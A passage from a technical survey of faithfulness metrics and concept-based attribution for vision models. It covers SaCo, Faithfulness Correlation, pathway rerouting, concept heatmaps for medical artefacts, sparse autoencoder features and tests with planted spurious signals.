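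The results depend on the filler too. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ranked more than 15 attribution methods by their deletion scores on a ResNet-50 and found that the ranking changed greatly with the filler. The ranking was also unstable on a vision transformer. A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose a pixel has value $x$ and weight $w$. Setting the pixel to zero changes the output by $wx$, while adding random noise changes it by an amount that depends on $w$ but not on $x$. Picard and colleagues proved that, on a linear model, Input×Gradient gets the best possible deletion score when pixels are set to zero, and the plain gradient does when noise is added. Insertion rankings on the ResNet-50 were more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the model's training data.

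### How SaCo works

SaCo tests one map for one image as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by score and divide them into $K$ groups of equal size, usually ten.
2. Add up the scores in each group $G_i$ to get its salience $s_i$.
3. Replace one group with the image's mean value, leave the rest of the image intact, and record how far the model's confidence in its original prediction drops. Repeat this for every group.
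4. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher salience causes at least as large a drop, add the difference in salience to the total. Otherwise, subtract it.
5. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences, ignoring their signs.

As a formula, with the groups in order of salience and $\Delta_i$ for the drop from removing group $i$, the coefficient is

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} |w_{ij}|}, \qquad w_{ij} = \begin{cases} s_i - s_j & \text{if } \Delta_i \ge \Delta_j\\ -(s_i - s_j) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

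Suppose three groups have saliences of 6, 3 and 1, and removing each one lowers the model's confidence by 0.10, 0.30 and 0.05 respectively.

| Pair | Difference in salience | Confidence drops | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 3 | 0.10 and 0.30 (wrong order) | −3 |
| First and third | 5 | 0.10 and 0.05 (right order) | +5 |
| Second and third | 2 | 0.30 and 0.05 (right order) | +2 |

The terms add up to 4 and the differences to 10, so the coefficient is 0.4. The coefficient ranges from −1, when every pair is in the wrong order, to 1, when every pair is in the right order. Random scores should give a coefficient of 0 on average, because each pair is as likely to be right as wrong.

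A map with saliences of 6, 5.8 and 1 would put the first two groups in the same wrong order, but its coefficient would be 0.96 because those two saliences are almost equal. Both maps would have the same deletion curve.

However, SaCo uses the sizes of the scores only in a limited way. Adding the same amount to every group's salience changes nothing, so saliences of 106, 103 and 101 also give 0.4. With only two groups, the coefficient would be 1 or −1 whether the scores were 10 and 1 or 1.1 and 1. Only the order of the confidence drops matters, so the result would be the same if removing the second group lowered the confidence by 0.11 instead of 0.30. SaCo therefore tests whether the groups with the largest gaps between their scores are in the right order, but not whether the scores are proportional to the regions' effects.

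Removing one group at a time leaves most of the image intact, but it makes each drop a leave-one-out score. In the earlier example of boat and water, removing either lowered the output by only 0.1 because the other remained. If removing a flag lowered the output by 0.15, SaCo would penalise a map for ranking the boat above the flag. The filler can still cause missingness bias.

The test also works for models that don't classify. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) applies it to a transformer that estimates a person's pulse from video and measures how much masking changes the predicted pulse signal.

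### The 2024 results on ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B

Wu and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on three vision transformers: ViT-B, the larger ViT-L, and DeiT-B, a version that needs less training data. The table gives their ImageNet results, averaged over the three models. "Gradient-weighted rollout" is the later, simpler version of Chefer and colleagues' method, and ATTCAT is another method that combines attention with gradients.

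| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Chefer and colleagues' original method | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| ATTCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
| Attention rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
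| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| CP-LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| Basic LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

No method scored close to 1, and basic LRP and CP-LRP did little better than random scores would. The ranking also depends on the number of groups. ATTCAT ranks sixth with five groups but almost matches the best method when there are 20.

Gradients helped more than combining layers. With ten groups, adding gradients to the last layer's attention raised the coefficient from 0.184 to 0.378, while combining attention from all layers without gradients raised it only to 0.245. This is consistent with Chefer and colleagues' earlier masking tests, in which their method did nearly as well with the last layer alone.

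CP-LRP's near-zero score is harder to reconcile with earlier results. In Achtibat and colleagues' test on ViT-B/16, which removed regions cumulatively, CP-LRP beat attention rollout even without the γ-rule. The results may differ because of the test, the implementation of CP-LRP, or both. Wu and colleagues didn't test AttnLRP or ViT Shapley.

They also scored random maps with SaCo and with four older measures, all of which remove pixels cumulatively. On the older measures, random maps did about as well as several real methods and sometimes beat them, including Chefer and colleagues' original method. Random maps consistently scored near zero on SaCo. This is useful, but it follows from how SaCo is calculated and doesn't show that SaCo ranks the real methods correctly.

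SaCo's rankings correlated with those of the older measures at only 0.18 to 0.22, while the older measures' rankings correlated with one another at 0.48 on average. Wu and colleagues conclude that SaCo captures an aspect of faithfulness that the others miss. The low correlation fits that view, but a noisy measure would also correlate poorly with the others.

The older measures sometimes contradicted each other. Integrated Gradients ranked best on the three that remove the highest-scoring pixels first, but worst on the one that removes the lowest-scoring pixels first. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such reversals need not be measurement errors, because the general idea of faithfulness doesn't specify which comparisons to make. In the boat and water example, for instance, the boat alone gives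 an output of 0.8 out of 0.9, so a map of the boat would score well on a test of whether the highlighted region is enough for the prediction. But removing the boat also leaves 0.8, so the same map would score poorly on a test of whether the prediction needs that region.

### Faithfulness Correlation

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed a measure that uses the sizes of both the scores and the drops. Faithfulness Correlation removes many random sets of pixels, all of the same size, and correlates each set's total score with the resulting fall in the output:

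$$\mathrm{FC} = \underset{S}{\mathrm{corr}}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\ \ f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image with the pixels in $S$ replaced by a filler. Bhatt and colleagues warned that the estimate may be inaccurate because one can test only a sample of the possible sets.

In the 2026 benchmark of 13 methods, Nishankar and colleagues found that average scores on the measure were all close to zero and barely separated the methods. A Friedman test, which checks whether some methods consistently rank above others across models, showed no evidence of a difference (p = 0.57).

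The settings probably explain much of this result. Each set contained 224 pixels, less than half a per cent of the image, and removing so few scattered pixels is unlikely to change any model's output much. The benchmark also used only 20 sets per image. Over 20 samples, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$. The scores for individual images varied by 0.22 to 0.25, as expected from chance alone.

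In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues call the measure indistinguishable from noise and attribute this to the models' tolerance of masking. That can't be the whole explanation, because the benchmark's scores for the convolutional ResNet-50 were also close to zero (−0.024 to 0.054). They also compare average scores with the variation between single images. Averages vary much less, by only about 0.02 for 100 images, so some of the differences may be real, though too small to be of much use. The two papers share a first author and report the same range of scores, so the second isn't independent confirmation of the first.

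The benchmark's conclusion is limited to this set size, 20 sets per image and a single random seed. Larger sets can give much higher correlations. In Covert and colleagues' similar test on bone X-rays, for example, ViT Shapley reached 0.707.

The benchmark also included a related measure, Faithfulness Estimate, which separated the methods somewhat better, but not significantly after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). Its score for Grad-CAM was 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S.

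### Pathway rerouting

SaCo, Faithfulness Correlation and the insertion and deletion curves measure only the model's output. The model can produce the same output for a masked image as for the original through a different internal route. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) calls this pathway rerouting. For example, a mask might leave a speckled pattern that activates features the model didn't use to recognise the boat in the complete photograph. The map would get a high insertion score without showing why the model had recognised the boat.

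To show that this can happen, Zhang and McMillan built Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), which optimises the insertion score directly. For each of five fractions of the image, from 10% to 90%, EQO searches for the mask that keeps about that much of the image and gives the highest class score. The masks can blend a pixel with the filler instead of keeping or replacing it completely. Each mask lies inside the next larger one, and the attribution map is the average of the five.

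They then added a constraint called ClipGrad. At each step of the search, ClipGrad blocks the part of the update that would move the model's internal activations for the masked image further from their values for the complete image. If an activation is 2 for the complete image and 2.5 for the masked one, the update can lower it but not raise it.

One test uses a completely black image. For each of the 999 ImageNet classes that the model doesn't already predict for this image, the method searches for a mask that makes the model predict that class. The image contains no evidence for any of them, but the filler is the dataset's average colour, so the mask can draw patterns in shades between black and grey. On the vision transformer DeiT-Small, the unconstrained method made the model predict the target class in 99.5% of trials, and the constrained method did so in 0.1%.

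The 99.5% result shows that a mask can create evidence that isn't in the image, but not how much it does so when the method explains an ordinary photograph. The 0.1% result is less informative because ClipGrad keeps the activations from moving away from those for the black image, which makes it very hard to produce any other class.

The next table gives results for ordinary photographs on DeiT-Small. "Similarity" is the cosine similarity between the last attention layer's outputs for the masked and complete images, where 1 means the outputs point in the same direction. The last column gives the share of the insertion score that remained after Zhang and McMillan masked the patch tokens that most supported the original prediction, and a high share suggests rerouting.

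| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Similarity | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.488 | 0.171 | 0.860 | 0.364 |
| AttnLRP | 0.518 | 0.061 | 0.861 | 0.467 |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.609 | 0.165 | 0.918 | 0.397 |
| EQO without constraint | 0.844 | 0.184 | 0.826 | 0.453 |

Unconstrained EQO has by far the best insertion score but the worst deletion score of the four, so using both tests gives some warning. Its internal activations also differ most from the original ones. ClipGrad's activations are highly similar to the originals, as expected, because it constrains them directly.

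The last column, which should be the most independent evidence, doesn't single out unconstrained EQO, because AttnLRP has a slightly higher share. Zhang and McMillan got a much clearer result on convolutional networks with a similar test, in which they switched off the internal channels that most supported the original prediction. Unconstrained EQO kept 79% of its insertion score on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet-50, while the other methods in the main comparison kept 36% to 46%. Switching off the same number of random channels on VGG16 had almost no effect on any method. The case for rerouting is therefore stronger for convolutional networks than for vision transformers.

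Most attribution methods don't search for masks that maximise the output, so they have less opportunity to exploit rerouting. MoXI does choose patches by the model's confidence, but it keeps or removes whole patches, so it has less freedom to draw patterns. Zhang and McMillan say their measures can rank methods but can't certify them. Masking an image always changes the internal activations to some extent, and Zhang and McMillan set no threshold for how much change makes an explanation wrong.

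## Concept heatmaps: locating medical image artefacts inside a model

A concept heatmap shows which parts of an image contain evidence for one human concept, such as "ruler", regardless of the predicted class. A class map may highlight one corner of a skin photograph without showing whether the model detected a ruler, a few hairs or the edge of the lesion there. Comparing the class map with a concept heatmap can help to identify the feature. But a model can represent a ruler without using it for the diagnosis, so overlap between the two maps doesn't prove that the ruler affected the prediction.

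*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) used concept heatmaps to locate artefacts in skin photographs, images of the digestive tract and chest X-rays. Some artefacts were already in the data, such as band-aids, which appear only next to harmless moles in the skin photographs, and pacemakers, which are more common in the X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts. The researchers also added a black circle, like the view through a microscope, to 20% of the melanoma photographs; a timestamp to 10% of the digestive-tract images that showed disease; and extra brightness to 10% of the X-rays with enlarged hearts. They trained two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

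### Fitting a concept vector

To find a concept vector for "ruler", one runs the model on images with and without rulers and records the activations at one layer. Pahde and colleagues kept each channel's largest activation across all positions in the image, then trained a linear classifier, a support vector machine, to separate the two groups. The classifier's weights form the concept vector $h$. For a new image $x$ with activations $a(x)$, the concept score is

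$$s(x) = h \cdot a(x)$$

A high score suggests that the image contains a ruler. Pahde and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well the scores rank unseen images. This is the probability that a random image with the artefact scores higher than a random image without it. At the best layer of the convolutional networks, the AUROC was at least 0.98 for all six artefacts they tested. For the vision transformer, they used only the last layer, where the AUROC was 0.97 or higher for five artefacts and 0.86 for pacemakers. The transformer's best single neuron did worse than the concept vector on every artefact. For band-aids, for example, its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.97 for the concept vector.

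The scores also help correct the labels. Some of the highest-scoring images contained a ruler or pacemaker that nobody had labelled. A user can correct these labels, refit the vector and repeat the process.

### Why a classifier's weights can mislead

Training chooses a classifier's weights to separate two groups, and the best weights may be nonzero for channels unrelated to the concept. Suppose channel 1 responds to both rulers and hairs, while channel 2 responds only to hairs. If $r$ is 1 when there is a ruler and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the amount of hair, the activations are $(r + d,\ d)$. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 gives exactly $r$, so the ideal classifier has weights $(1, -1)$. Someone who took these weights as the model's representation of a ruler would wrongly conclude that a ruler lowers channel 2.

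The pattern-based vector measures how the activations change with the label instead:

$$h^{\text{pat}} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}$$

Here $t$ is 1 for images with the artefact and 0 for the others, so the formula reduces to the average activations with the artefact minus the average without it. If rulers and hairs occur independently, the result in the example is $(1, 0)$, which is how adding a ruler changes the activations.

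The pattern-based vector is worse at detecting rulers because its score is $r + d$, so a hairy image without a ruler can also score high. It is better for removing the concept, because subtracting a multiple of $(1, -1)$ would also raise the hair channel. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend using classifier weights to find images and the pattern-based vector to change the model.

It is less clear which vector to use for heatmaps. With the pattern-based vector, hairs would appear as evidence for a ruler. With the classifier's weights, hairs would receive positive relevance through channel 1 and negative relevance through channel 2. These cancel only if both reach the same pixels. Pahde and colleagues don't say which vector they used for their heatmaps.

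### From the vector to a heatmap

The heatmap traces the concept score back to the pixels. Each activation is first multiplied by the matching entry of the concept vector:

$$R = a(x) \odot h$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation takes these products as the starting relevances and carries them back to the image, producing a heatmap. Pahde and colleagues turned the heatmap into a mask using Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best divides the values into a high and a low group.

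This calculation doesn't use the class score. Concept relevance propagation, a 2023 method from some of the researchers behind AttnLRP, starts at the class score, propagates relevance back to a chosen layer, keeps only the relevance of the channels that represent the concept, and continues to the pixels. If the model represents a ruler but doesn't use it to predict the class, the ruler would show up in the heatmap of Pahde and colleagues, but concept relevance propagation should give it little relevance.

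### How well the masks match the artefacts

Pahde and colleagues measured overlap only for the timestamp and the black circle, whose exact locations they knew because they had inserted them. The table gives the lowest and highest results across four layers of each convolutional network.

| Network | Artefact | Share of relevance inside the artefact | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Timestamp | 0.18–0.53 | 0.26–0.60 |
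| ResNet50 | Timestamp | 0.28–0.74 | 0.42–0.68 |
| VGG16 | Black circle | 0.32–0.50 | 0.08–0.14 |
| ResNet50 | Black circle | 0.40–0.55 | 0.04–0.16 |

The masks for the timestamp were fairly accurate at the right layer. The best layer depended on the artefact, and the best one for locating an artefact could differ from the best one for finding images that contained it. For the black circle, the heatmaps marked only the border, so the masks missed most of the area. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the model representing the circle differently than a person does. If they are right, the heatmap may be faithful even though the mask overlaps poorly with the circle.

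For band-aids, rulers and pacemakers, the paper gives example heatmaps but no overlap scores. Someone studying a real artefact usually has no exact mask either, so they can't measure which layer gives the best overlap and choose that one.

There are no overlap scores for the vision transformer. Pahde and colleagues considered the available propagation methods for transformers unreliable, so they made its concept heatmaps by dividing each image into superpixels and using SHAP to estimate how much each one contributed to the concept score. They show examples for the timestamp and the black circle, and note that the fixed superpixels severely restrict the shapes the method can find.

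### Comparing a concept heatmap with a class map

A class map for "melanoma" may or may not highlight the area around a ruler, and the concept score for "ruler" may be high or low. Each of the four combinations supports a different conclusion.

| Class map highlights the ruler's area | Concept score | Reasonable conclusion | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | The model may rely on the ruler | It may use something else in the area, such as the skin beside the ruler |
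| Yes | Low | The model may use another feature of the area | The concept vector may be poor, or from the wrong layer |
| No | High | The model may represent the ruler without using it | The class map may have missed the ruler's contribution |
| No | Low | There is no sign that the model relies on the ruler | Both methods may have failed |

The first combination is the strongest reason to test for a shortcut, for instance by editing the ruler out of the picture. The last gives no evidence about other artefacts, because a concept vector can only find the concept it was fitted to.

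A heatmap can highlight something even when the concept is absent, so the concept score is needed too. Otsu's method, for example, divides any heatmap with varying values into high and low areas, so it produces a mask whether or not the image contains a ruler. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) shows a related problem with a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror. The tokens on the dog match the "animal" concept vector, but many also match the "person" vector fairly well, although there is no person in the picture.

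Agreement between the two maps is weaker evidence if relevance propagation produced both. For a given image, both maps then use the same calculation from the chosen layer down to the pixels and differ only in their starting relevances. If the propagation rules wrongly shift relevance from the lesion to the ruler, they can do so in both maps. A class map made by removing regions would be a more independent check on a propagated concept heatmap. For the vision transformer's superpixel heatmaps, a class map made from the same superpixels would be a less independent check, because it would share their borders and any missingness bias.

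### Removing the concept

Even an accurate concept heatmap can't show that the model uses the concept. Suppose the concept vector is $(1, 0)$ and the class score depends only on the second channel. The first channel may then detect rulers perfectly, but changing it has no effect on the diagnosis.

An intervention tests this by changing the activations and running the rest of the model. Pahde and colleagues used a method that subtracts a multiple of the concept vector:

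$$a'(x) = a(x) - \lambda(x)\,h$$

One can choose $\lambda(x)$ so that the activation along $h$ equals its average in images without the artefact. If the class score then changes, the direction affected the prediction.

The researchers inserted the artefact into images from every class and tested the method on them. A model that relies on the artefact does badly on these images, and removing the concept should restore some of its accuracy.

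| Model | Artefact | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Black circle | 25% | 58% |
| VGG16 | Timestamp | 67% | 88% |
| VGG16 | Brightness | 53% | 78% |
| ResNet50 | Black circle | 28% | 59% |
| ResNet50 | Timestamp | 62% | 92% |
| ResNet50 | Brightness | 44% | 76% |
| ViT-B/16 | Black circle | 27% | 30% |
| ViT-B/16 | Timestamp | 42% | 43% |
| ViT-B/16 | Brightness | 25% | 32% |

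The large gains for the convolutional networks are good evidence that the concept vectors captured much of what these models used. But the intervention can also damage other information. On skin photographs without the black circle, it reduced VGG16's accuracy from 85% to 42%. Applying it only to images that met a condition, such as a high concept score, avoided nearly all of this loss.

The vision transformer relied on the artefacts, because its accuracy on skin photographs fell from 81% to 27% when the circle was present. Yet removing the concept vector hardly helped. A second experiment suggests that the vector missed much of the artefact's effect. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer with a penalty on how strongly the class score responded to movement along the vector. This sensitivity fell from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy on images with the circle rose only to 31%. When they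 instead penalised sensitivity to the pixels in the circle's true region, accuracy rose to 59%.

The transformer's concept vector therefore detected the circle well, with an AUROC of 0.97, but was a poor indicator of how the circle affected the diagnosis. One possible reason is that the model represents the circle along several directions and the classifier needed only one of them to detect it. Whatever the reason, a failed intervention doesn't show that a model ignores an artefact.

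### Features that fire away from their cause

Attention mixes information between tokens, so a heatmap of their concept scores shows where the information is stored at that layer, which may not be where in the image it came from.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied this in the image encoder CLIP ViT-L/14. They found its concepts with sparse autoencoders, which learn concept directions without labels. A sparse autoencoder converts a token's vector $u$ into a much longer list of features $z$, then reconstructs the vector from them:

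$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(u - b)\big), \qquad \text{loss} = \|u - \hat u\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

Here $\hat u$ is the reconstruction. The second term of the loss keeps most features at zero for any given token. Ideally, each feature then stands for one recognisable concept. People usually interpret a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active.

The patch where a feature is most active may not contain what activated it. A feature that Han and colleagues call "Despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor. When they used AttnLRP to trace its activation back to the image, the relevance fell on spilled pills. They report that the feature activates only when the image contains both the pills and a frowning face.

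Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand, looking for ones that were active far from their apparent cause. Such features were rare before layer 9 but made up about 14% of those inspected at layer 22. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the judgement was subjective, and the 14% figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The first 100 features may also be unrepresentative, because this kind of autoencoder trains its early features to be useful without the later ones, which tends to make them more general.

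Han and colleagues checked the traced maps with an insertion test that measured the feature's activation instead of a class probability. Patches chosen with AttnLRP restored the activation faster than patches chosen by the feature's own activity. AttnLRP also beat Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP. The KernelSHAP comparison is hard to interpret because KernelSHAP's accuracy depends on the number of model runs, which they don't report. Still, the results suggest that propagating a concept score through a vision transformer is more workable than Pahde and colleagues assumed.

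*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), by the same three researchers, extends the work. One feature at layer 22 was active at seemingly arbitrary places, but the traced maps marked three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. The feature appears to represent "three". The method also works for features of the class token, which has no position in the image. One of these features responded to green areas across the whole scene.

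Kim and colleagues used the same encoder and the same kind of autoencoder, so their paper isn't an independent confirmation. They describe the maps as "attributional evidence" for a feature, whereas the 2025 paper called them causal. Their more cautious wording seems right, because inserting patches into a blank image shows that the patches are enough to activate the feature there, but the feature may have had other causes in the complete image.

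### SuperActivators

Spread-out activations also make concept scores noisy. Goldberg and colleagues compared tokens that people had labelled as part of a concept with tokens from images without it. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the labelled tokens scored above the 98th percentile of the tokens from images without the concept. But most images that contained the concept had at least one token that scored that high. They call the tokens with extremely high scores SuperActivators.

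Their explanation is that some attention heads look for a concept and write the same concept back into the tokens. If $s_i$ is the concept score of token $i$, such a head updates it to

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \underset{j}{\mathrm{softmax}}(\gamma s_i s_j)$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are the strengths of writing and reading. A token with a high score attends more to other high-scoring tokens, so its score grows faster. For example, take ten tokens with scores of 1, 0.5 and eight zeros, and set both strengths to 1. After one update, the scores are 1.29, 0.71 and 0.15. The gap between the top two tokens has grown from 0.5 to 0.58, and the gap between the second token and the rest has grown to 0.56. After many layers, the highest scores would become relatively similar again, but Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models have too few layers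 to reach this point.

They found such heads for every concept and model they studied. Switching off these heads reduced the gap between the highest scores and the rest more than switching off random heads did.

SuperActivators are useful for detecting a concept. With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a model that processes images and text, a detector based on each image's highest token score had an F1 score of 0.83 on the COCO photographs. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found.) Averaging the scores over all tokens gave 0.67, and prompting the model directly gave 0.69. Detection usually worked best with a threshold that only 5–10% of the tokens on the concept exceeded.

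Goldberg and colleagues also used SuperActivators to locate concepts. They ran nine attribution methods with two targets: similarity to the general concept vector and similarity to the average of the SuperActivators in each image. The table gives F1 scores against human masks for CLIP ViT-L/14, with vectors from linear classifiers. It also includes the raw similarity of each token to the target, which needs no attribution method.

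| Method | COCO: concept vector | COCO: SuperActivators | Pascal: concept vector | Pascal: SuperActivators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| RISE | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| SHAP-IQ | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| FullGrad | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
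| CALM | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| MFABA | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Raw similarity | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

SHAP-IQ estimates interactions between regions, and FullGrad adds up gradient terms from all layers. CALM treats the location of the evidence as a hidden variable, and MFABA follows the image as small changes push it towards a different prediction.

The SuperActivators matched or improved the score of every attribution method, but many of the gains are within the margin of error. The F1 scores are also higher than the equivalent intersection over union scores would be. For a single image, an F1 of 0.40 corresponds to an intersection over union of 0.25. The comparison used only images that contained the concept and at least one SuperActivator, so it doesn't show how often the maps would mark an absent concept.

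The raw similarity to the concept vector beat all nine methods on both sets of photographs, though LIME beat it with Llama on Pascal, 0.71 to 0.59. Han and colleagues' traced maps did better than raw activations, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two tests measure different things. Comparison with a human mask of a dog measures how well a map covers the whole dog, whereas the insertion test measures how well it finds whatever activates the feature. If a token on the dog's back has a high score because of the dog's face, the raw map can do better against the mask and the traced map can do better on the insertion test.

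### ConEx and concept maps for vision transformers

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) calls localised concept explanations for vision transformers an open challenge. Its method uses a language model to suggest visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model to outline them. The concept vector is the average activation for segments with the attribute minus the average for segments of other concepts, much like the pattern-based vector. On convolutional networks, ConEx multiplies a map of the concept by the relevance of the matching channels to the class. The result highlights a beak only where the model represents it and uses it for the prediction.

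For vision transformers, ConEx produces concept vectors but no maps, because a token's position may not match the location of its evidence. Other papers do report concept maps. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) trained one autoencoder on the patch tokens of CLIP ViT-B/16 and another on its vector for the whole image. They measured how well the patch features aligned spatially with human-annotated masks of objects and their parts. Their method scored 49.1 on Part-ImageNet and 50.7 on COCO-Stuff, compared with 44.3 and 44.5 for the best of three earlier methods.

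These maps show where tokens represent a concept, but they don't show that an existing classifier used the concept there. Benou and Riklin Raviv tested the effect on predictions by suppressing a single feature within the true outline of an object part. For "snake body", this lowered the probability of the predicted class by up to 16.7 percentage points on average. Suppressing the feature outside the outline had much less effect, and suppressing random features had almost none. But they had trained a new classifier on the autoencoder's features, so the test shows what that classifier relied on. The maps of Han and colleagues trace features back to their evidence in an existing model, but they start from the feature rather than a class prediction. The challenge that Elisha and colleagues describe therefore remains open for maps that combine a concept, its location and its effect on an existing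 classifier's prediction.

None of the main experiments by Pahde, Goldberg, Elisha and their respective colleagues directly compares superpixel Shapley maps with concept heatmaps on a vision transformer. The closest comparison, by Elisha and colleagues, used a ResNet50 on ImageNet. SHAP maps for the class had an insertion score of 47.5 and a deletion score of 15.5. Combining SHAP with the concept maps improved these to 57.0 and 9.8, and the standard version of ConEx, which uses relevance propagation, reached 59.2 and 8.3.

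## Planted spurious signals: can attributions reveal them?

Someone checking a classifier for spurious features may want to confirm that it relies on a feature they already suspect, find one that nobody suspects, or establish that a sound model relies on none. An attribution method can be good at one of these tasks and useless for another.

Ordinary datasets are poorly suited to testing whether attributions reveal spurious signals, because nobody knows every feature a model relies on. Researchers therefore plant an artificial signal in the training images of one class, check that the model has learned to use it, and see whether the attributions reveal it.

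### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three signals: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on images from the pre-puberty group.

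Training on such images doesn't guarantee that a model relies on the signal. The researchers checked this with a spurious score, which for signal $s$ and class $c$ is

$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x+s) = c \;\big|\; f(x) \neq c\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted class for image $x$, and $x+s$ is the same image with the signal added. If a model predicts other classes for 1,000 X-rays, and adding the tag changes 900 of those predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. A model counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The comparison leaves out models that rely on a signal only partly.

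### Three measures

Each measure compares two attribution maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Task | Measure | Maps compared | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming a suspected signal | Known-signal detection | Spurious model's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that highlights only the signal | High |
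| Finding an unknown signal | Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models' maps of an image without the signal | Low |
| Clearing a sound model | False alarm | Normal and spurious models' maps of an image with the signal | Low |

A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal model's map with the ideal map. Its score should also be low, because a normal model doesn't rely on the signal.

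The study tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, and Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. These are the results for hand X-rays.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: normal model against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
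| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur: known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps can confirm reliance on a visible signal such as the tag. But the maps from normal models, which ignored the tag, also resembled the ideal map. On the dog photographs, the two kinds of model hardly differed. With the plain gradient, similarity to the ideal map was 0.71 for spurious models and 0.76 for normal ones. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it. The scores may also partly reflect how blank the maps are, since any mostly blank map will resemble the ideal one, which is blank except at the tag.

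Guided Backprop had the highest known-signal score for the tag, but its maps looked alike for spurious and normal models even on images without the tag. The paper cites earlier studies that found such methods insensitive to the parameters of a network's later layers, which would explain the resemblance.

The known-signal scores for blur were very low, but the appendix also gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. This makes the finding that attribution maps miss blur less certain.

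The results for unknown signals are also less clear than Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that the maps don't warn of them. For three of the four methods, the cause-for-concern score for the tag was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the spurious models' maps did differ from the normal models' maps. The maps of two normal models trained from different random seeds might differ just as much, and the measure has no baseline for this. An auditor also usually has no normal version of the model to compare with.

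The cause-for-concern measure also assumes that none of the images the auditor inspects contains the signal. An unknown signal is much easier to find when some of the inspected images contain it, as with the copyright mark on the horse pictures.

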